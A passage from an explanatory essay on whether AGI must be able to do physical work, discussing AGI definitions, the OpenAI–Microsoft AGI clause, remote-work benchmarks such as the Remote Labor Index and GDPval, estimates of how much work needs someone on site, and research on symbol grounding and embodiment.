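| Nilsson's employment test | In part | It could do 8 to 14 of the 22 sample jobs |
| Ng | Yes | The whole test takes place on a computer |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at level 2 or higher | Only non-physical tasks count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Almost certainly | Remote jobs between them use all ten abilities |
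| Hendrycks and colleagues, Replacement AI | No | Physical tasks count |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unclear | Motor control counts, but its weight is undecided |
| Brin, self-improvement | Probably | AI research is mostly remote work |
| Brin, anything a person can do | No | It cannot load a dishwasher |

The system would also fail the coffee test and the Metaculus question.

### Whether to leave out the body

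The best reason for leaving physical work out of a definition of AGI is that poor hardware can hide ability. A person who loses the use of their hands doesn't become less intelligent, and an AI shouldn't get closer to AGI merely because its owners have bought better grippers. Including physical work also makes AGI depend partly on the price of motors and the durability of artificial skin. If slow progress on such hardware holds robots back, AGI could go unannounced until long after AI has taken over most office work and research, a change many people would want to know about sooner.

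But loading a dishwasher takes control as well as hardware. A fairly simple way to tell which one caused a robot to fail is to have a person operate the same robot remotely, using only its cameras and sensors. If the person can load the dishwasher without breaking anything, the hardware was good enough, and the fault lies in the AI that was controlling it.

Speed raises a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly. They consider processing speed "at least partly cognitive" because it depends on how a system thinks, but note that it also depends on hardware and networks. They therefore recommend measuring it across all ten faculties instead of treating it as a separate faculty. A system that always finds the right answer a second too late to avoid a hazard could still do excellent legal work,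 but it would be unsafe to let it drive.

Hendrycks and colleagues also test some skills related to physical action. Their speed tests include reaction time and "pointer fluency", in which the AI uses a mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. In part of their visual reasoning test, the AI looks at a picture of a suitcase and must work out which path the zip should follow to close it. An AGI must therefore control a mouse pointer well and know how to close the suitcase, but it doesn't have to be able to close it. If moving a pointer is cognitive, it is hard to see why moving a simulated hand is not, since neither requires a physical motor.

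As a compromise, researchers could test motor control in a simulation, or on a standard robot that people also operate, and count it as one more cognitive ability. Touch is harder to include because a simulation has to model it well. Burnell and colleagues leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the first version of their list. They expect all three to be useful for cooking and manufacturing, but think their importance for intelligence is still unclear.

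The argument from control is a good reason to say that AGI must be able to control a body in real time. It doesn't support the usual, stronger claim that AGI must do paid physical work, because that also depends on whether anyone can build a robot that is cheap, strong and safe enough. The term Replacement AI already covers AI that does such work.

### What has depended on the wording

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the resulting contract term, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term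 through OpenAI's announcements.

The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had used a different standard. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. That standard requires neither physical work nor generality. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

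In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had applied the definition in OpenAI's charter, it would have had to decide whether that definition covered physical work such as plumbing. No one has announced that the panel ever considered the question. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, and two months later they rewrote the agreement.

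On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been removed. The day before, OpenAI had published a new set of principles that put less weight on AGI than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

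One promise in OpenAI's charter still depends on how AGI is defined. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival likely to automate all remote work by the end of 2028 may already meet that condition, but not if AGI must also do physical work such as plumbing, which would require better robots.

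## The Remote Labor Index and which work counts as economically meaningful

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests fairly directly how close AI is to automating remote work. It gives AI agents 240 projects that people have already done for money, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, and checks whether the agents do them as well. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a standard that a client would accept. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 per cent. Even a score of 100 per cent would not settle whether AI could do most valuable work, because that also depends on how much of the economy is physical and on how one counts it.

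### How the index works

Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work of the professional who did it. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. Another asks for a web game in which identical falling objects merge. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to the professionals. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train their systems on them.

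The AI gets the brief and the files but may not ask questions. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They don't use a detailed checklist, because a design can include everything the client listed and still look amateurish. The work doesn't have to be perfect, and the AI may leave out something minor if the professional did too.

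The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. They spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison, which was enough because so much of the AI's work was obviously bad. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved and its mistakes became harder to find.

The share of projects that the judges accept is the "automation rate". It gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 building design, so the researchers also count the money. The best agent of 2025, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Another measure, "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if clients use AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply than a person:

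autoflation = 1 − (total cost with the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost with people only)

Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $800 for another, and AI can do only the $200 project, for $10. The automation rate is 50 per cent because AI can do one of the two projects. Autoflation is 19 per cent because the total cost of both projects falls from $1,000 to $810.

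### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Agents submitted an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. More than a third of the submissions were incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted files. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

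In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a Remote Labor Index score of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, when no earlier published score had exceeded 4.2 per cent. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the new model a score of 41.3 per cent. The same page lists 17.9 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so more than half of the rise since 2025 came with Fable 5.2.

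Some of the earlier rise, from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent, probably came from better test conditions. In 2025 an average attempt cost $2.34. For the 2026 tests the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a second AI agent to criticise its work, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in AI use, several times the median price of a human professional's work. Most attempts presumably cost less, since the Center chose a limit that few would reach. But a client who pays for failed attempts needs to know the cost per accepted project, which the automation rate doesn't measure.

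The tests still need human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, the client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it supplied was malformed, which a judge has to open the file to see.

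Other tests also suggest that the best models are still some way from replacing office workers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but an employer may have little use for work that is only two thirds complete. A month later, Hong (2026) tested two newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

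### GDPval and the 60 per cent rule

OpenAI's test of valuable work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the "predominantly digital" occupations that earn the most in total. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared unlabelled results from the AI and a human expert.

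Patwardhan and colleagues identified digital occupations using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled each task as digital or not. The researchers weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of its total weight.

An occupation can therefore be up to 40 per cent hands-on and still count as digital. A laboratory manager, for example, might have five equally weighted tasks, three done on a computer and two that involve handling samples. The job would qualify, but GDPval includes only tasks that can be done on a computer. Even if an AI did all three of those perfectly, the laboratory would still need someone to handle the samples.

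In 2025 experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1 as at least equal to a professional's in 47.6 per cent of GDPval comparisons, when no agent scored above 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests measure rather different things. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average and comes with precise instructions, while the average project in the index took 29 hours and was more likely to involve video, animation or 3D design. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out this work lowers the score, so 41.3 per cent on the index doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of remote work.

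Other exclusions probably raise the score. The index leaves out work with clients, such as tutoring, work in teams, such as project management, and jobs whose results take weeks to judge, such as search engine optimisation. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, unwritten know-how or private data. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100 per cent and still do worse than people at remote work they didn't test. A hypothetical system that does every remote job would have to do all of this work too.

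Both benchmarks also leave out physical work, including work that the remote projects depend on. One brief in the Remote Labor Index calls for a new bathroom and furniture plans for an apartment. Somebody had to visit the apartment to take the photographs and measurements that the client supplies, and the brief requires the contractor to verify all dimensions on site. The index tests only the design work between those two steps. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but someone presumably had to build the devices to find out that they worked.

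Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, is more open about this limit than most people who use the term AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, but says the definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

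### How much work needs someone on site

O*NET can also give a rough measure of the work that these benchmarks omit. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* describes it as a database of facts about more than 1,000 US jobs. Besides the lists of tasks, it includes questionnaire answers about working conditions and activities, such as how often a job requires work outdoors and how important operating vehicles or machines is to the job.

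Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman used these answers to identify occupations that people could do entirely from home (*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, 2020). One disqualifying answer was enough to exclude an occupation, so any that required daily work outdoors counted as impossible to do from home, however much paperwork it also involved. This test is much stricter than the GDPval rule, which would count an occupation with 80 per cent desk work and some essential driving as digital.

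They found that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages, assuming equal hours. The average remote job therefore paid about 45 per cent more than the average on-site job. The shares vary a great deal by occupation:

| Occupations | Share of jobs people could do from home |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% |
| Education and libraries | 98% |
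| Business and finance | 88% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% |
| Sales | 28% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5% |
| Transport | 3% |
| Construction | 0% |
| Food preparation | 0% |

Dingel and Neiman consider 37 per cent an upper limit, because they ruled out only jobs with an obvious obstacle to remote work. Their method counts nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work remotely, which seemed sensible in April 2020, when schools were teaching online. If teachers have to be in the classroom, the share of jobs that can be done remotely drops to about 31 per cent. When Dingel and Neiman classified occupations by their own judgement instead, they got 32 per cent of jobs and 42 per cent of wages.

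On these figures, at least 63 per cent of US jobs and 54 per cent of wages require someone to be on site. A system that could do every remote job would therefore cover less than half of US work by either measure, which falls short of the "most" in OpenAI's charter. In California, it would cover more than half in San Jose, where remote jobs make up 51 per cent of jobs and earn 66 per cent of wages, but not in Bakersfield, where the figures are 29 and 36 per cent.

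It would fall further short in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do more than 40 per cent of jobs from home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but fewer than 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey. These figures may be too high for some countries, because they assume that each occupation involves the same activities as in the United States. The method gives 14 per cent for Ghana and 21 per cent for Laos, but worker surveys that Dingel and Neiman cite suggest roughly 5 and 9 per cent.

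All these estimates treat an occupation as either wholly remote or not remote at all, but AI could take over part of a job. It could write up a nurse's notes while the nurse goes on lifting and washing patients, and the 37 per cent figure would include none of that. One survey that Dingel and Neiman cite measured shares within jobs, and the median US worker said that only 6 per cent of their job could feasibly be done from home. If 63 per cent of jobs need someone on site, the median worker has one of those jobs, so a low figure is to be expected. But a figure this low suggests that many on-site jobs contain little remote work for AI to take over.

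Counting hours worked at home gives another range. In 2018 fewer than a quarter of full-time US workers did any work at home on an average day, and those who did usually spent well under half their working hours there. This probably understates how much work could be done at home, because it measures only what people did. In the first week of April 2020, respondents to an online survey did more than 60 per cent of their working hours at home. That figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because people who work at a computer are more likely to answer online surveys and many on-site workers had temporarily stopped working.

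### Jobs, hours, wages and housework

Hours and wages aren't the only ways to measure "most" valuable work. Suppose a village has ten workers. Four write software and keep accounts for 40 hours a week, at $40 an hour. The other six cook, clean and care for the elderly for 25 hours a week, at $20 an hour. Each worker also spends 20 hours a week on unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, which would cost $20 an hour to hire someone for.

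| What is counted, per week | Remote | Total | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Paid hours | 160 | 310 | 52% |
| Wages | $6,400 | $9,400 | 68% |
| Paid and unpaid hours | 160 | 510 | 31% |
| Wages plus the value of unpaid work | $6,400 | $13,400 | 48% |

An AI that did all the remote work would do most of the village's valuable work as measured by paid hours or by wages, but not by the other three measures.

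Wages are the usual measure of work's economic value because they reflect what buyers will pay, but they give odd results for housework. If two neighbours stop cleaning their own homes and pay each other to do it, the same floors get cleaned, but the measured value of work rises. A definition of AGI that ignores unpaid work also ignores many of the things people most want robots to do, such as laundry.

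Wages also change once AI starts doing the work. If competition from AI cuts the price of the village's remote work from $40 to $2 an hour, that work's share of the total paid for work falls from 68 per cent to about 10 per cent. A company could then automate all the remote work and find that the work no longer counted as "most" valuable work. To avoid this, a definition has to use prices from before the automation.

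Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. They argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark includes chip design, biology and AI research, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to choose a test for frontier models, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI can do most human work, because a field can employ millions of people and still have little use for an expensive model.

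### When a robot's work counts

A video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows that it can do the task at least once. To count as economically meaningful, the robot's work should meet conditions like those of the Remote Labor Index, which compares AI's work with a paid professional's and includes failures in the score.

For work to count as economically meaningful, someone should be paying for the result, and ideally paying again after seeing how well it went. Money from investors, or from a company that wants publicity, shows only that somebody hopes the robot will be useful. Housework can count, since a family that buys a robot to do its laundry is paying to have the laundry done.

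The robot should also work without hidden human help. The most obvious kind is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, but someone might also lay out the dishes beforehand or pick up whatever the robot drops. Such help can make good business sense if the owner discloses it and includes its cost. If it is hidden, a viewer can't tell how much of the skill is the robot's.

Finally, the robot's error rate, speed and full cost, judged together, should compete with a worker's. Suppose a worker in the French laundry with the towel-folding machine costs $20 an hour and folds 100 towels in that time, or 20 cents a towel. At 68 per cent of that speed, the machine has to cost less than $13.60 an hour to be cheaper. If one person at $20 an hour looks after four machines, their wages add $5 an hour to the cost of each, leaving $8.60 an hour for the purchase price, electricity and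 repairs. Over 18 hours a day, every day of the year, that is about $56,500 for each machine. If every machine needs its own attendant, folding by machine costs more than folding by hand even if the machine is free.

How much an error matters depends on the task. The towel-folding machine, with its 99.5 per cent success rate, fails about once every three hours, and someone folds the towel again. A robot that loaded 40 plates and glasses every evening and broke 0.5 per cent of them would break about 73 a year. Errors matter much less in remote work, because a client can delete a bad logo and the AI can try again for a few dollars.

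Scores from simulations don't include these costs. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that general AI models are getting better at controlling robots, but it can't show whether anyone would pay for the work or how often a real robot would need human help.

For a physical version of the Remote Labor Index, researchers would have to test robots on paid jobs at real addresses and count the breakages and the hours of human help. It would also be much slower to run, because six robots can't all repair the same leaking pipe, whereas researchers can give six AI agents the same brief at once and compare their files months later.

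## What language models know about the physical world without a body

According to the developmental claim, a mind cannot become general without sensing and acting. Language models are a test of this claim because they learned most of what they know about glasses and dishwashers by reading. Older models such as GPT-3 are the clearest cases, since they trained on text alone. Today's leading models also train on images, which gives them something like sight, but they still learn mostly without moving around or handling anything.

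### Why words might need a body

The best-known argument for the claim comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by relying on what they know about the world, as codebreakers sometimes do when they decipher dead languages. A person with no first language would keep looking up characters without ever learning what any of them mean. Harnad thought that a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the person with no first language.

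In Harnad's solution, a system first stores copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, which let it tell one horse from another. Next it learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to that category. It can then learn some words from descriptions alone. If it has learned "horse" and "stripes", it can recognise its first zebra after hearing that a zebra is a striped horse. So in Harnad's view, only some words need to be learned directly through the senses.

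Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that he was criticising programs that follow explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would help to solve the problem. Language models are neural networks, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem for those trained only on text. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers that it works out from other words.

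*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to do everything people can do in the world of objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell the difference. Harnad wanted a robot partly because he thought it would escape the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following a program's instructions, without understanding a word. Since he would be doing everything the computer does, he concluded that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. Harnad argued that if someone hands Searle the output of the robot's camera, Searle is no longer doing everything the robot does, and if he does the looking himself, he is actually seeing.

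Hauser (1993) objected in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that Harnad had undercut his own test by also holding that no behaviour is evidence that anyone else has a mind. If so, it is hard to see why adding more behaviour should help.

A prediction in Harnad's 1991 paper matters more to the developmental claim than the paper's test does. He doubted that a machine could pass even the ordinary, conversational Turing test without a robot's abilities. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it knew them only by hearsay. He noted that many species can get around in the world without language, but none has language without that ability. The psychologist Robert French went further in *Peeking behind the screen*, arguing that only something that had a nearly human body and had lived a human life could pass a rigorously judged test.

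French's prediction has done badly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that language models could pass a five-minute Turing test. French could fairly reply that this test was not rigorous, and nobody has yet held the two-hour adversarial version that Metaculus requires. But the hearsay problem plainly doesn't show up in ordinary talk about ordinary objects, where it was supposed to.

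Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, says he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but denies that it understands anything. He argues that its words are parasitic on the experience of people who have seen and touched the things the words name. He adds that understanding feels like something, and that ChatGPT has no feelings. He may be right about both, but neither implies that a machine without a body will fail at any particular task, and work such as accounting could be done correctly without feeling anything.

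### Intelligence from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion by building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators, rather than through typed input and output. His robot Allen had no central planner. Its lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, so Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near and then scurry off. A second layer made it wander, choosing a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks did without a detailed internal model because "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date.

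Brooks also argued from the history of life. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react. This goes beyond Moravec's paradox because it treats moving and reacting as a foundation for language and reasoning, as well as a harder problem.

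Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start with them, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was good evidence about robots in 1990, but language models did start with symbols, and they have got much further in language and reasoning than the robots that followed Allen. The time evolution took also doesn't show that one ability depends on another. An animal has to find food before it can do anything else, but an AI in a data centre gets its electricity from the grid. Brooks's view has more support for physical skills, and he now applies it to robot hands in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025).

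### Who defends the claim now

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report based on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human behaviour is continuous with that of chimpanzees and dolphins. They also allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and think a body may be the key to the "actual" kind, but they don't name a task that would distinguish the two.

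It is hard to infer from known examples that intelligence requires a body, because those examples share many other traits. Every intelligent agent before computers was also made of cells and had to eat. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists symbol grounding among 23 requirements for general intelligence and acknowledges that researchers have only one example to work from, humans.

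*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) supports its case with Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment on kittens. In each pair, one kitten walked around, turning a carousel that carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to use their eyes normally. This is strong evidence that kittens need to move to connect sight with movement, but much weaker evidence about reasoning, which Held and Hein did not test. The passengers also recovered within days once they could walk about freely.

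Paolo and his co-authors also argue that language models have no reason to care whether what they write is true, while an agent that had to keep itself going in the world would learn the value of truth. But their idea of a body is so broad that an intelligent network router qualifies, because it senses traffic and adapts to it. By that standard, an AI agent that runs programs, sees them fail and learns from the failures would have a body too.

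Yann LeCun, who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his case on data. Text comes in discrete symbols that people have already tidied up, while the physical world is continuous and noisy, and he thinks methods that work on one will not carry over to the other. He often remarks that no AI has the physical skill of a cat. In talks he has compared a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, then:

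16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model, which no one could read in thousands of lifetimes. However, this is an argument for learning from video and other sensory data, which a camera can collect without hands or legs. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) notes that LeCun's work on "world models" barely mentions a body as a requirement.

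Tan and Jaiswal think a body is required, because language only interprets reality. A caption that describes "a person smiling" suggests happiness, which the picture may not support. A language model asked why a banana is ripe enough to eat must ultimately rely on the fact that people have eaten bananas of that colour without falling ill. Tan and Jaiswal also predict that most careful researchers will not believe in AGI until a robot has coped with uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. They may be right about what would persuade researchers, but a system can be general before anyone is persuaded.

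### The Chinese programme

The Chinese government backs the claim with funding. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces official support to a Beijing city policy of May 2023. A national guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI. In February 2025 Beijing planned to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots, and the following month the premier's annual report to the legislature mentioned embodied intelligence for the first time.

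Hannas and colleagues also collected public statements by leading Chinese scientists, whose claims about embodiment differ. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, counts it as one of three paths to AGI, along with large models trained on big data and emulation of the brain. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo expects a language model to serve as a robot's brain, which suggests that much of the intelligence could come before the body. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin describe two widely held views of embodied AI: the developmental claim that it is an essential path to AGI, and the definitional claim that it is part of what AGI means.

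These selected statements can't show what most Chinese researchers think. The spending is also weak evidence, because a country with a large manufacturing industry has good reason to want capable robots whatever its researchers believe about minds. Hannas and colleagues themselves caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI.

### Colours, directions and bears

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read. It cites the "octopus test", a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually impersonates one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight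 it off with some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that no system, however large, can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

Chatbots now give usable advice about bears. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not, but it had only two people's small talk to learn from, while a language model has read many accounts of bear attacks. This explanation attributes the octopus's failure to how little it had read, whereas Bender and Koller wanted to show that no amount of text would be enough.

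Colour gives a cleaner test because researchers can measure it. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the internal representations of colour words in models trained only on text with a standard colour space, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched well beyond chance, with orange near red in both, for example. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

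In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a language model could connect the relations it had learned between words to something outside language. They showed models a few small grids, typed out as text, with a word such as "left" to describe where an object was. They then tested the models on related words missing from the examples, such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numerical codes that screens use for colours. The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, could often apply the missing words. To check that it wasn't just recalling grids from its training data, Patel and Pavlick rotated the directions, so that every direction word had a new meaning but the words kept the same relations to one another. GPT-3 could still do the task, but it did much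 worse when they assigned the words at random, which destroyed those relations.

These results suggest that a learner who reads enough of Harnad's dictionary gradually builds something like a map of how words relate, without place names or a north arrow, instead of going round in circles. Linking a few words to what they refer to is then enough to work out the rest. Those links must still come from outside the dictionary, so Harnad was right that some grounding is necessary, but it may take only a handful of examples rather than years of physical experience.

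*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Some questions had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others asked how much people experience what the word refers to through each of the senses, or through actions with body parts such as the hands, legs or mouth. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work. The models' ratings agreed most with people's on the non-bodily questions, less on the senses, and least on movement.

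This is the best experimental support from language models for the developmental claim, but it has limits. Models that were also trained on images came closer to people's answers on the visual questions, though they had no bodies either. The test measures whether a model can guess how strongly people associate "ladder" with their legs, and a model could do that poorly but still know how to place a ladder safely. The models tested also date from around 2023. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) starts from the same gap and examines how further training narrows it. That narrowing would be hard to explain if only a body could supply what is missing.

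Training on images as well as text doesn't fill every gap in a model's knowledge of the physical world. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapts a method that psychologists use on people, based on sentences that imply how something looks without describing it. For example, an egg in a frying pan has a different shape from an egg in a carton. The models, which had learned from both images and text, picked up on implied colour and shape, but not on implied size, orientation or loudness. The last three depend a good deal on where the observer is standing, which captioned photographs rarely record.

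Newer models do better at tasks that need knowledge of space and objects. GPT Astra could direct a humanoid robot around a kitchen it had never seen, and the score on one simulated robotics test more than doubled between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. These results show that such knowledge was still improving quickly in late 2026, in systems that mostly learn without a body. They don't show what the models learned from text alone, because the models also train on images and their developers don't fully disclose the rest of the training data.

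### People who cannot see or cannot move

Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human understanding of language depends on bodily experience, a model trained on text can't understand language as people do. Researchers can test whether human understanding depends on bodily experience by studying people who have lacked some of that experience since birth.

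People born blind can understand how colour works, though philosophers once assumed they could only memorise facts about it. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they reasoned in much the same way about whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had apparently learned how colour works from conversation and general knowledge. Language models, by contrast, tend to know the colours of particular objects but have a weaker grasp of how colour works.

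Blindness is also a problem for LeCun's calculation. A child born blind gets none of those 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves but still grows up generally intelligent. Touch and hearing carry much less data, so general intelligence can't depend on the quantity.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, help test whether intelligence depends on movement, because many never crawl or walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease and found that their intelligence was normal on average. That year James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer also reported that toddlers who had never walked did about as well as others at searching for hidden objects, a skill that psychologists had often attributed to crawling. Results are worse for the most severe form of the disease, but children who can barely move are also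 very hard to test.

A mind can become general without sight or with very little movement, but this doesn't show that it could do so without both, or with no senses or movement at all. Children with this disease can see, hear and feel, and can usually get other people to move things for them. Blind children explore with their hands. Harnad wrote in 1991 that taking away vision leaves a mind intact but that taking away every sense probably would not, and no human case can settle whether he was right. All these people also inherited brains that evolved in moving animals, and a neural network does not.

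### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept Harnad's problem but argue that solving it doesn't require a body. They agree that symbols need a consistent connection to something outside themselves, but think it can be something digital. They define intelligence as having four properties (motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience) and try to show that a system can have each of them without a body.

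Prediction is the easiest. Language models predict text extremely well, and whatever one thinks of their understanding, they do it without bodies.

Ma and Narayanan define motivation as requiring some way to rank one state of the world above another. Living things rank staying alive above dying, but a developer can also give a model a ranking by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. This seems right, although the requirement is weak enough that even a thermostat meets it by ranking temperatures.

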